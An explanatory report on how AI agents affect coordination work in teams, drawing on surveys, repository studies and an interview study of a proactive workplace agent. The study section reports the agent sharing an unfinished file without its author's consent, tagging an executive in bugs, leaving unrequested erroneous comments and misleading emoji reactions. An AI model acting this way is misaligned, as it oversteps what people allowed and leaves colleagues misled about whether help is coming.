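It can be hard to tell in advance which kind a piece of context will be. Larsen-Ledet imagines a quality inspector who also chairs the staff welfare committee and asks for an email summarising complaints about test equipment. The right email depends on which role the inspector is writing in and who will read it. Stating both might be a chore, or it might make the inspector realise the complaints belong with the committee. Larsen-Ledet offers the distinction as a way of looking at AI tools and has no data on how much of each kind people do.

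Some evidence suggests that people notice the mundane kind of coordination work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees and asked roughly half of them what they want from an AI. These respondents explained why they wanted qualities such as thoroughness and a grasp of context, and 16% of their explanations were about not having to supply context repeatedly. A team can write the context in a shared file, but somebody then has to keep the file up to date.

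Getting an AI tool to work in an organisation also takes work. MIT Sloan describes research on employees who built AI tools for their whole organisation on top of their normal jobs. They found out by trial and error what the AI could reliably do, reviewed its output with colleagues in other departments, and adapted the tool each time the models changed. Leaders often didn't see this work. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of one project, focuses more on office politics. The author had to deal with a territorial manager and colleagues' worries, and one bureaucratic obstacle delayed the project for months until a senior academic stepped in. This is one side's version of a dispute, but few plans for adopting AI would include this kind of work.

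### Nurses and a sepsis alarm

The best-known hospital case is older than today's agents. In 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a machine-learning program called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. It used the hospital's records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors can treat if they catch it early, though early detection is difficult. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes what happened next.

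The program couldn't treat patients, so nurses on the hospital's rapid response team watched its display and phoned the emergency doctor when it flagged someone. These calls were awkward because the nurse was usually elsewhere in the hospital and hadn't seen the patient, while the doctor had. The designers had planned for the phone calls, but the nurses worked out for themselves how to make them tactfully. They learned to read the patient's record first, pick a good moment, and phrase the warning so that it didn't sound like a challenge to the doctor's judgement. Elish and Watkins called this repair work, because the nurses were mending working relationships that the new tool had disrupted.

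Grudin's test is less clear-cut here than for the meeting scheduler. The nurses did the extra work and patients stood to benefit, but most nurses would presumably find that reasonable. The case therefore supports counting the calls as skilled work and giving the nurses time for them, but it isn't much of an argument against the program.

More recent interviews suggest that organisations still overlook this kind of work. For *Making the Invisible Visible*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed professionals in healthcare, finance and management who use AI systems every day. They found that workers' experiences of the systems didn't match what organisations expected, and they argue that many adoption efforts fail because workers are "often invisible" in decisions about how AI is designed and used. Because the study spans three industries, it gives less detail than Elish and Watkins about what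 happens in any one ward.

### Workslop

AI users can create extra work for their colleagues by passing on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularised the term in 2025. They surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of it passed between colleagues of the same rank, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers.

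The researchers put the cost of workslop at $186 a month for each affected employee. At that rate, BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates, a company of 10,000 people with 4,000 affected would lose about $9 million a year.

The $9 million figure shouldn't be taken very seriously. Collins (2025) points out in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that the survey had no question about what people would have received without AI, and that office workers were sending each other bad documents long before 2022. The survey covered poor AI work but not good AI work, so it couldn't have found a net benefit. Respondents also had to guess whether AI was involved. Collins, who read the questionnaire, says the question about time covered the whole month, whereas BetterUp reports the two hours as the average per incident.

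Even the share of people who send workslop is unclear. Axios reports that 18% of AI users admitted to sending it, while BetterUp reports that 53% of employees admitted to doing so "at least some of the time". BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the findings, which *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents alongside an advertisement for the company's coaching platform.

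One of the researchers, Liebscher, has since supplied part of the missing comparison. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, Liebscher says that the nearly two hours is about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI, which is close to the 25 minutes in the invented example above. If so, AI accounts for roughly a sixth of the time, and the $9 million falls to about $1.5 million, which is still a real cost but far below the headline figures.

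The complaint does seem to be common. Choudhuri and colleagues asked respondents what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 whose answers they analysed, 187 (18.9%) objected to senders who leave the checking, cutting or rewriting to the reader. Some had colleagues who attach a note asking the recipient to verify the AI's output, which one respondent described as "subcontracting the work to ME". All the respondents work for one technology company. The question was also open-ended, so the 18.9% is the share who thought to mention the problem, not how often it happens.

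### Reviewing what agents write

Software projects keep detailed records of who reviews what, so researchers can count the work instead of asking people to remember it. On GitHub, the site where many open-source projects store their code, a contributor submits a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the code.

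*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2025 records of 294 widely used projects with predictions based on their earlier records. The projects received more pull requests and merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the prediction. Because AI reached all the projects at about the same time, the study had no unaffected group for comparison and can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025.

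The cURL project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. AI-generated reports raised the number of reports maintainers had to read to find one real flaw from about six to twenty or thirty. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

The work also shifts towards the most experienced people. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the first release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. They compared developers in the programming languages that Copilot supported with developers in other languages, which is a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison. Pull requests from the least active contributors rose by 17.7%, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code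 changes of their own. Copilot in 2021 was a forerunner of today's agents and only suggested code as a person typed. An agent that can write the whole change presumably makes producing code even easier relative to checking it.

The extra review work per change looks fairly small. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people's review conversations took 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. If that is typical, the burden comes mainly from the number of changes that agents make possible.

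Another AI can review an agent's work, but this was still unusual in the data that Selvanayagam (2026) collected in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. One company's AI product had reviewed another's work in only about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests, or 45,000 of them. An AI reviewer also doesn't necessarily reduce the work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's own AI reviewer, their maintainers wrote more review comments and handled more pull requests. People opened many more pull requests in the first month after adoption, apparently because reviewing them seemed to take less effort.

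How much work a pull request makes for its reviewer also depends on what the sender did first. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Most didn't reject AI-written changes on principle. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for whichever of these a pull request lacks, because the reviewer has to supply them. These were answers to a questionnaire, and a tired reviewer with a long queue may be less patient. Still, nearly everything on the list is articulation work that the sender either does or leaves to somebody else.

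### Where coordination time does fall

Some of the repository evidence favours agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests slightly sooner than people's, though the difference varied by product. Projects merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex fastest, while those from another agent, Devin, attracted much more discussion. The researchers suggest that agents often get small, well-defined jobs, which are quick to check.

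Another possible explanation is that nobody reviewed some of the agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects reviewed a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, although the gap was closing. Skipping a review saves time that day, but whether it saves time over a year depends on what the reviewer would have caught.

Xu and colleagues cite two studies outside code review. Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) found that developers with access to Copilot shifted their effort towards coding and away from project management and coordination. Song and colleagues (2024) found that projects with Copilot needed more time to coordinate combining everyone's code. The findings are compatible because the first study looked at how individuals spend their time and the second at how long the project takes to combine their work, so this could be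 another case like Maya's hour and the team's 15 minutes. It is also hard to know whether people who spend less time on coordination need less of it or just do less.

An AI note-taker saves somebody from writing the minutes and lets colleagues read the summary instead of attending the meeting. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an interview study, quotes a project lead at a software company whose note-taker left out assigned tasks and invented others from passing remarks. Once people rely on the notes, fewer of them attend, so fewer can spot such mistakes. One project lead's experience doesn't establish an error rate, and note-takers have probably improved, but a team that uses one should have somebody who attended check the task list. Checking the list takes a few minutes, much less time than writing up the meeting.

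The most convincing case that agents can remove coordination work, at least in principle, involves people who currently do far too much of it. Xiao and Holloway (2026), in *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating*, point out that in teams where members have different abilities, disabled workers and their closest colleagues do much of the unseen coordination. A Deaf designer in a fast spoken discussion may depend on a colleague to pass on what was said. With good live captions, the designer can follow directly and can ask to go back to a decision instead of asking what they missed. Nobody has to do the relaying any more, so the work hasn't moved to someone else. Xiao and Holloway haven't yet tested their wider proposals, in which an agent would also manage handoffs and keep track of who is doing what.

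### What people got from the work that disappeared

Sometimes an agent removes coordination work that people would have been better off keeping. In *Beyond the Org Chart*, Rosenthal and Iqbal (2026) interviewed 24 people who work on products at a large technology firm that had enthusiastically adopted AI. They asked how AI had affected each person's own work, their work in the product team and their professional interactions. The benefits included smoother collaboration between peers, but Rosenthal and Iqbal also concluded that AI was changing informal practices such as mentoring and putting at risk the feedback people get from their professional networks.

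Interviews are a good way to study informal mentoring, since project trackers don't record casual conversations. But these interviews can't show how much mentoring has declined, or whether it has declined at all in companies less keen on AI. The study covered 24 people at one firm, so it is more useful for identifying what to look for than for estimating how common it is.

Suppose a new programmer on Maya's team asks an agent how the refund code works instead of asking Maya. Both save time, but Maya doesn't learn what the programmer didn't understand, and the programmer misses other advice she might have given. Afroz and colleagues found open-source mentors who had noticed this kind of loss. One wrote that a contributor's code used to show where they were confused, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM". Another had enjoyed correcting beginners' mistakes but now felt like free labour for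 robots. Some of the people Choudhuri and colleagues spoke to at Microsoft said that AI was taking over tasks that once went to junior colleagues, and wondered how those colleagues would learn.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants read short scenarios about doing work tasks with or without AI, then answered questions about how likely they would be to ask colleagues for help. Those in the AI scenarios were less inclined to ask. Using the AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it, protected against this drop. People's intentions in an imagined office may not match what they do in a real one. Maya's team could easily try a shared workspace by having the new programmer put questions to the agent in the team chat, where Maya can see them and add what the agent left out.

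## What happened when an agent joined working teams' chats and documents?

A team chat where an agent answers questions also contains jokes, arguments, half-formed plans and calls for help. Laboratory experiments mostly leave these out because they bring strangers together for a short, invented task. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied established teams doing their normal work with a proactive agent they call Team Agent.

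### How Team Agent worked

More than 20 teams at one large technology company used Team Agent over five months. Qadri and colleagues don't name the company, but all of them work at Google. The teams did research, product development and technical support. People and the agent produced over 41,000 turns of conversation, more than 11,000 of them from the agent. If 20 teams had all used it for the full five months, the agent would have responded about five times per team per working day. Some people had it for only a week, so the busier teams probably got many more responses.

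The developers gave the agent its own account, so a team could add it to chats, documents, code repositories and bug trackers (shared lists of software faults) much as it would add a new colleague. Each team had its own copy with its own memory. People could call on the agent by tagging it or messaging it privately. Without being asked, it could also file a bug based on something it read in the chat, schedule a meeting, turn a discussion into a document, or point out that work no longer matched an earlier decision. It also coached people on how they spoke to one another. The developers instructed it to be friendly and let it respond with emojis.

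The consent and privacy settings were fairly thorough:

- Every member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined their team.
- A team administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists it could open, and members could change its access to individual files.
- It could start private conversations only with people on a list of those who had agreed to them.
- The developers kept the content of private conversations out of what the agent used in group chats.
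- Anyone could add #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent reading it, and a team could remove the agent from a chat altogether.

These settings created some work of their own. To use #NoAgent, a writer has to predict what the agent might do with a message, which is hard with a new kind of colleague. An administrator had to set up and explain the list for private messages, and one person didn't remember anyone on their team agreeing to receive them.

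In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, for an average of 45 minutes each. Eleven interviewees were software engineers, and the others were program managers, research scientists and a product manager. Four had used the agent for five months and four for a week.

### Old files and new versions

A team's shared folder mixes settled decisions with drafts, abandoned ideas and notes people wrote to think something through. People who work together usually know which is which and rarely label them. Team Agent treated every file as equally current and authoritative. It would bring an out-of-date or speculative note into a live discussion and, as one interviewee put it, talk about it "like it's the law of the land". It missed the unwritten rule that a document records what its authors thought at the time and can lose its authority without anyone marking the change.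 Teammates who knew the history had to correct the agent.

This caused more trouble when the agent compared documents. Team Agent mistook the differences between an old plan and its replacement for contradictions, and left comments saying that something was wrong or needed updating. One interviewee described developers arriving in the morning to notifications about these comments and leaving their normal work to deal with them, which mostly meant confirming that nothing was wrong. The document software had no easy way to undo all the agent's contributions at once.

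A human reviewer who noticed the mismatch would probably have asked one colleague whether the older version still mattered, if only to avoid the tedium of writing twenty comments, which doesn't give an agent a reason to check first.

The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents, although people trying out ideas in a chat haven't yet decided whether any of them deserve a record. One interviewee's team had many documents that nobody ever opened. People could easily ignore them, but the agent could presumably treat them as current later.

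Other evidence suggests that Team Agent wasn't unusual in this. Lindley and colleagues had a similar problem in their shared repository, where agents consulted the written goals first while the team's thinking changed in meetings. *SlackBench* (2026) tested 33 models and agent set-ups on simulated research projects in which decisions change over time across chats, documents and code. The best system answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and most agents scored below 66%. An agent that gets one answer in five wrong can still be useful to somebody who asked the question and knows to check, but it is much less welcome if it interrupts a discussion with the same answer.

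### Who should do what, and who should see what

Team Agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Tagging someone in a bug tracker usually means they are expected to act on the bug. According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent confused being present in the organisation with taking part in the workflow, and so treated an executive as someone who fixes bugs. The researchers thought the tags only added noise to the workflow. Someone presumably still had to find the right people to fix the bugs.

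In another team, a colleague asked how a poster was coming along. Its author replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the unfinished poster, which was in the team's folder. It had permission to open the file, but the author hadn't agreed to let it share the file. A colleague would also have understood "can't wait to show you" to mean later. The author had to explain to everybody that the poster wasn't ready, and by then anyone in the chat could have opened it.

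It isn't obvious what settings would prevent this. The developers strictly separated private and group conversations, which protects confidences but also stops the agent from using them tactfully. One interviewee compared the agent with a good program manager, who uses what they hear in private to guide the group without repeating it. Another pointed out that even engineers couldn't always tell what to share widely and what to keep within the team. Where a team used one copy of the agent in several channels, people worried that something from a 20-person chat would turn up in one with 1,500 people.

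Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles this problem differently in its own teams. Its *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a few security boundaries, each around a whole workspace, with everything inside open to every person and agent. This spares people from deciding about each file, but it wouldn't have protected the poster, which was already in a folder that the team shared. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Jaime DeLanghe, the chief product officer of the workplace chat service Slack, suggests that people should feel confident leaving rough drafts in the open and trust their colleagues to read them in good faith. That may be good advice, but it asks people to give up the rule that the agent broke, and it comes from a company that, like Anthropic, sells agents that work better the more they can read.

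### Debates, jokes and long exchanges

Team Agent also handled ordinary disagreement poorly. When members of one team expressed different views in a discussion, it offered to arrange a meeting to resolve the matter, although they were happy to discuss it in the chat. The offer was unnecessary because teams often think through problems by disagreeing and don't need a mediator. The people in the debate then had to respond to it, and another interviewee explained that turning down a proposed meeting with a colleague is awkward even if neither of you wanted it.

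Yet a similar suggestion worked well elsewhere. One interviewee was glad when the agent proposed turning a long back-and-forth into a meeting. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent asked two people dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread, and another interviewee thought it had behaved very nicely.

Qadri and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent could detect. It could count messages and see how quickly they arrived, but it often couldn't tell what they meant to the people who wrote them, and a productive debate can look the same as a pointless one. The large channel is easier to judge because two people filling it with messages inconvenience many readers whether or not their discussion is productive. An agent can probably manage this kind of traffic quite well if the team limits it to crowded channels.

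The agent had even more trouble with jokes. After someone made a sarcastic remark in a team chat, it sent a private message objecting to the language and the mood. A teammate would have known the person well enough to recognise the joke, and known that a little sarcasm was normal in that chat.

Timing is difficult even when a message is useful. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested timing separately from content in *When Should AI Chime In?*. They had 89 people hold typed conversations in groups of two to four about a research topic or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that could have helped their group, and each marked the best moment for a message and the range of acceptable moments. AI models then received the same messages and had to decide when to post them.

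| Who chose the moment, and what they could see | Matched at least one participant's ideal moment |
|---|---|
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% |
| Models, with the next five turns | 22.4% |
| Models, live | 19.0% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% |
| A random choice | 3.7% |

In the live test, the models posted 46.4% of their messages earlier than any participant would have found acceptable, and only 1% too late for everyone. The outsiders posted 39.7% too early, so part of the difficulty is that nobody knows where a conversation is going. The best model in the live test, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a rate of 32.8%, better than the outsiders'. But Wang and colleagues found that about 93% of the models' written justifications for speaking were based only on the message's relevance. Almost none addressed whether to wait, and a model that works this way will interrupt whenever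 it has something relevant to say.

The participants unanimously chose the same ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, though for 77% there was at least one moment that everybody accepted. An agent therefore doesn't need to find the ideal moment, but it will sometimes annoy somebody in a team of any size.

### An emoji that looked like help

Many teams use emoji reactions to show that someone has seen a message or is handling it. Team Agent added reactions too, and one interviewee said this could "muddle the waters" of the chat because people had to work out what the agent's emojis meant. Another said that when the agent reacted to a thread where somebody needed help, "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it".

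On Maya's team, it might happen like this:

1. Luis writes in the chat that a customer has been charged twice and asks whether anyone can look into it.
2. The agent reacts to the message within seconds, but does nothing about the charge.
3. Maya and Tom each glance at the chat, see that Luis has had a response, and go back to work.
4. Luis sees the reaction too, and waits.

The interviewee called this a "bystander effect", after the psychological finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. The agent missed the rule that responding to a call for help is a small promise. If Tom had reacted, Maya would have been right to leave the problem to him, and Luis could have asked him about it an hour later. When the agent reacts instead, the person who needed help has to realise that nobody is coming and ask again.

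This failure is worse than the unnecessary comments in one respect, because nobody is notified of it. Everybody knew about the comments, which wasted a morning, but a missing reply looks much like the silence of a busy team. Missing replies also damage the awareness that the agent was there to support. In the London control room, colleagues could act on a raised voice or a pointed stare because they could rely on what it meant.

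Emojis can work well between people and agents if the team agrees on what they mean. In a channel that DeLanghe uses at Slack, a person's reaction to a message adds an item to a list and an agent does the task, so the reaction accurately signals that the work is being handled.

The evidence for the bystander effect at the company is one person's account, and nobody measured how often it happened. The chat records should make it easy to check whether requests for help waited longer for a human answer when the agent had reacted first.

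### What the agent did well

One engineer had posted a design document in the chat and heard nothing for a month. A technical lead then asked Team Agent for "a cool design doc", and the agent found the document, which the lead approved. This saved the engineer from chasing the lead, and the lead from searching a month of messages for something they may not have known existed. It also didn't create work for anyone else, which is rare among the cases in the study. Because the agent was answering a request, an agent that only responds when asked could have provided the same benefit.

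One interviewee said the agent's unprompted work had also uncovered a bug, by a route "that I think no human would have possibly tried". People tend to test software in the ways they expect others to use it, so an agent that tries something odd can find faults they would miss. But the same interviewee said the agent's unprompted investigations had filled documents with wrong diagnoses. Stopping them would have prevented the clutter, but the team would probably not have found the bug.

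In another case, the agent privately told someone that their work had departed from the team's plan, and they were glad to know. It did something similar when it flagged successive versions of a document as contradictions. Both times it compared two things and reported a mismatch, which was useful when the plan was still in force but a nuisance when a newer version of the document had replaced the older one.

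People also relied on the agent for routine coordination, such as keeping track of changing project information, handling administrative tasks and connecting related projects. One interviewee called it a "lifesaver" but also described the developers' lost morning, so the interviewees don't divide neatly into supporters and critics.

### Why people disagreed about the same behaviour

In a channel the whole team could see, an engineering lead once told Team Agent to stop talking. The agent replied in a private message that it appreciated the direct feedback but would prefer to receive it privately. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and a colleague thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour. But a similar private message about tone "freaked" out the colleague of the person who had made the sarcastic joke.

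Part of the difference is that the agent had a point in the first case and had misunderstood a joke in the second. But people also disagreed about whether an agent should comment on someone's conduct at all, and they were judging its standing in the team as much as the quality of its advice. One interviewee said feedback was a manager's job and should never be an agent's. Another welcomed career advice from senior people but would strongly dislike it from any agent. A manager thought an agent could be useful for reporting bad behaviour in the chat that a team might be afraid to tell its manager about. Others wanted an agent that would challenge them, as a good program manager does.

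People also had different ideas of what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member trusted it more because it was sociable. Another interviewee compared it with a personal assistant and pointed out that no real assistant sends you emojis to maintain your self-esteem. The developers had given the agent one friendly manner for everyone, so it was bound to suit some people better than others.

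People's reactions also depended on whether they felt they had chosen the agent. Members who saw it as their own team's experiment were patient with its mistakes, and one compared it to a puppy with potential that you don't trust yet. Another, who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us", resented it for speaking the most when it was the least invited. Everyone had signed a consent form, but consenting may not feel like much of a choice when your team is adopting the agent anyway.

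It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. One interviewee compared it to an intern with nine people giving it instructions. When the interviewee asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but the interviewee had no idea what, if anything, had changed in its memory. A team can't easily settle a disagreement about an agent's behaviour if its members don't know how to change that behaviour.

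*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with a much more restrained agent, called Emily. Emily collected feedback from each person after a meeting and passed it on anonymously before the next one. It then asked the recipient to set a goal and recall a time when they had failed to meet it. In a laboratory study with 28 people in seven groups, participants rated their meetings better on four of five measures after using Emily. Speaking times also looked more even, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Every group met first without the full procedure, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

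The results were weaker when ten people at a small consulting firm used Emily in their own meetings, with no measurable improvement in meeting quality. Most declined to give colleagues feedback and instead used the agent to reflect on their own behaviour. Junior employees saw more benefit in it than senior ones, who already found it easy to say what they thought. Recipients also couldn't judge how much weight to give a comment without knowing who had made it. Many of the firm's meetings had only two people, so advice about letting everyone speak didn't fit well, and anonymous feedback could only have come from the other person. Emily passed on colleagues' opinions and Team Agent mostly gave its own, but neither could adapt its feedback to the relationship between the people involved.

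### Moving to private channels

Several interviewees felt that Team Agent was watching them, and one said "it feels like big brother". Another felt they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained. Qadri and colleagues note that the agent's data collection was functionally no different from that of the company's email and chat systems. But an email system doesn't message people privately about their tone, so they have less reason to think about the data it holds.

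Some people moved their conversations elsewhere. One interviewee described taking sensitive hiring discussions to channels the agent couldn't see. Another used private spaces just to keep some independence from it. One team had valued its chat as a place for candid conversation, and a member felt the agent's presence worked against this.

Moving a conversation about hiring to a private chat is sensible, and people did that before there were agents. Moving everyday work there is a bigger problem. The agent can then read less of what the team is deciding and has to rely more on old documents, which it already handled badly. Colleagues outside the private chat also lose track of what is happening. If Maya and Tom discuss a delay privately so the agent won't comment, Luis won't see the discussion either.

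DeLanghe describes a similar problem at Slack, where agents' reports miss whatever happens in private channels. She thinks that once a company has separated out the truly sensitive material, people move to private messages mainly because they dislike being seen in the middle of their work. This fits what the interviewees said. She suggests that colleagues trust one another more, but that wouldn't have helped people who were uncomfortable because an agent criticised their jokes.

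It isn't clear whether people used the shared chat less overall, though one interviewee guessed that their team might be doing so. By contrast, *GCAgent* (2026) reports that the number of messages rose by 28.8% in a 350-day deployment of agents in group chats. That deployment aimed to revive dormant groups where people exchanged interests and solved problems, so more conversation was a success. It might not be in a work team since, as DeLanghe points out, more messages can mean that people can't find what they need.

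### How far to trust the findings

Qadri and colleagues wanted to learn what the agent's presence would reveal about teamwork, not to measure how well it performed. They chose interviewees who liked the agent and others who didn't, and asked each for a time when it had helped and a time when it had had a negative impact. This is a good way to collect a wide range of cases, but the balance of good and bad stories is weak evidence of how often each kind happened. The vice-president's 16 tags could have come from one bad afternoon in five months. The researchers suggest that future studies use conversation logs, which would help to show how common such incidents are.

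There were no comparison teams without the agent, and the developers kept improving it during the deployment, so people who used it in different months may have been describing slightly different systems. All the teams worked for one company whose employees were already interested in new AI. Teams elsewhere might be less patient, or might have simpler documents and fewer channels to confuse an agent.

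Some of the agent's developers are among the paper's authors, which would normally be a reason to suspect a flattering account. However, the researchers who did the interviews had no part in building or deploying the agent. They controlled the recruitment, analysis and framing, and gave the developers only the final findings and anonymised quotations. They told the interviewees this to encourage them to be frank. This seems to have worked reasonably well, since the paper reports many embarrassing failures. But everyone involved had the same employer, and some people may have kept their harshest opinions to themselves.

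The biggest limit on generalising the findings is that the developers deliberately made Team Agent very proactive. Nobody had asked for the comments on old versions, the vice-president's tags, the poster, the offers of meetings or the misleading reactions. Companies can buy agents that are quieter by default. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a shared agent for Slack channels that offers unprompted updates only if "ambient" behaviour is switched on. An administrator defines the channels within which it keeps its memory, and can see a log of what it did and who asked for it. In Anthropic's own teams, people specify which agents may propose new work, and give an agent more freedom only as it proves reliable.

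Anthropic reports good results from working this way, including an agent whose suggested changes to error messages helped more new users get started. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and its account includes no critical users like the interviewees who disliked Team Agent. An agent that waits for a request should avoid most of the interruptions, but it could still base an answer on a document that the team abandoned months ago.

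## How does an AI teammate change the way people work with one another?

Qadri and colleagues had no comparison teams, so they couldn't tell how people would have treated each other without Team Agent. Experiments can show this because researchers randomly assign who works with an AI. The drone-crew experiments of the 2010s measured how much information crew members passed on. Newer experiments test whether people still listen to each other, feel that they belong, and divide the work in the same way when a language model takes part. Their results differ a good deal, partly because the AI had a different job in almost every experiment.

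### The most talkative member of the group

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study of about 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, in autumn 2025. In small groups, the students had roughly 18 minutes to discuss by text chat whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that played the part of a fellow student. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the results in detail.

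The researchers used a program to score how each message related to earlier ones. If one student suggests waiting for daylight and another takes up the idea, the second student's "responsivity" score and the first student's "social impact" score both rise. The students also filled in a survey about how valued, accepted and connected they felt.

| Average score | Students with an AI | Students in all-human groups |
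|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages and less meaning per turn. Its social impact was about the same as the students', so they didn't ignore it. But compared with students in all-human groups, they took up their teammates' ideas about a third less and felt that their group shared influence less equally. Their own messages contained as much new information as those in all-human groups, so the loss was in how people responded to ideas rather than in the ideas they contributed.

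Suppose Luis asks in the team chat whether customers who were charged twice should get an apology as well as a refund. An agent answers at once with three sensible paragraphs. Tom was halfway through typing a doubt about the wording. He deletes it because the question now has an answer, so Luis doesn't hear from him.

Some of the findings are weaker than they look. The groups with an AI had two students and the others had three, so a student with an AI had only one other person to respond to. The difference in belonging was of borderline statistical significance. Students also took part less when an AI was in the group, but if the program scores participation as a share of the talk, the two students must average less than a third each whenever the AI takes more than a third.

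Among the AI groups, students felt less valued in those where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52). There were only 16 groups, and feeling less valued could also be the cause, because students who feel left out tend to go quiet and leave more of the talking to the AI.

The gap between the two kinds of group didn't measurably grow or shrink during the discussion, and the researchers concluded that the negative effect was immediate. But eighteen minutes is little time to adjust to a new teammate, and 33 groups may be too few to detect a gradual change.

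Other experiments with students had similar results. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an autonomous GPT-4 agent tended to dominate the group's thinking and planning. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial presented in 2026, all-human teams reported learning more from one another and considering people's ideas more inclusively than teams with an AI did.

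An AI can also influence what people say to each other when it isn't talking. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 69 people in 20 teams worked on a task for 40 minutes with a voice assistant. According to *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), a later version of the paper, teams were more likely to discuss whatever part of the task the assistant had just mentioned. This is useful only if the assistant mentions the right things.

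### Several weeks with the same agent

Nixon's research group also ran a longer experiment in an undergraduate course, reported in *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), with 48 students in 17 teams. Each week, the teams spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a typed chat with an agent called Alex Ivy, which decided for itself when to speak. The software limited the agent to about 30% of the turns, close to the 25% that would be an equal share in a team of three students and an agent. It therefore had much less chance to take over than the AI in the climber discussion.

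Nine teams had a challenging version of the agent, which asked what-if questions when the group agreed too quickly. Eight had a supportive version, which invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions others had overlooked. The supportive agent wasn't allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas.

After each session, students rated how helpful the agent had been and how well their team had collaborated, meaning whether members had combined different ideas, built on each other's and dealt with disagreements. Students found the supportive agent less helpful in every session, by a very wide margin (about 1.6 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary). One description of it was "annoying cheerleader". At first, its teams rated their collaboration lower than other teams rated theirs, but by the last session in the analysis they rated it higher. Positive words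 in the students' recorded reflections followed the same pattern.

After one session, teams with the supportive agent gave lower ratings for both helpfulness and collaboration, so an instructor judging the agents then would have mistakenly dropped it. Weekly helpfulness ratings wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because they stayed lower for the supportive agent. They mostly followed how much the agent had said that week, and students' trust in AI before the course made no detectable difference. A team that wants to know whether an agent is helping should therefore ask its members how they are working together, as well as what they think of the agent.

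It isn't clear that the supportive agent caused the improvement. It may have gradually made it normal to bring in quiet members, as its designers intended. But the less helpful teams found their agent, the more their collaboration tended to improve (a correlation of 0.64), so students may instead have grown closer by putting up with it together.

The voice-assistant experiment makes this second explanation more plausible. Some teams had an assistant that was deliberately unhelpful. These teams were the most cohesive in the experiment when the assistant had a robotic voice, but their cohesion was low when it sounded human. The researchers think people can easily treat a robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it, but find this harder with a human-sounding one. If that is right, making an agent more lifelike also makes it more harmful to the team when it is unhelpful.

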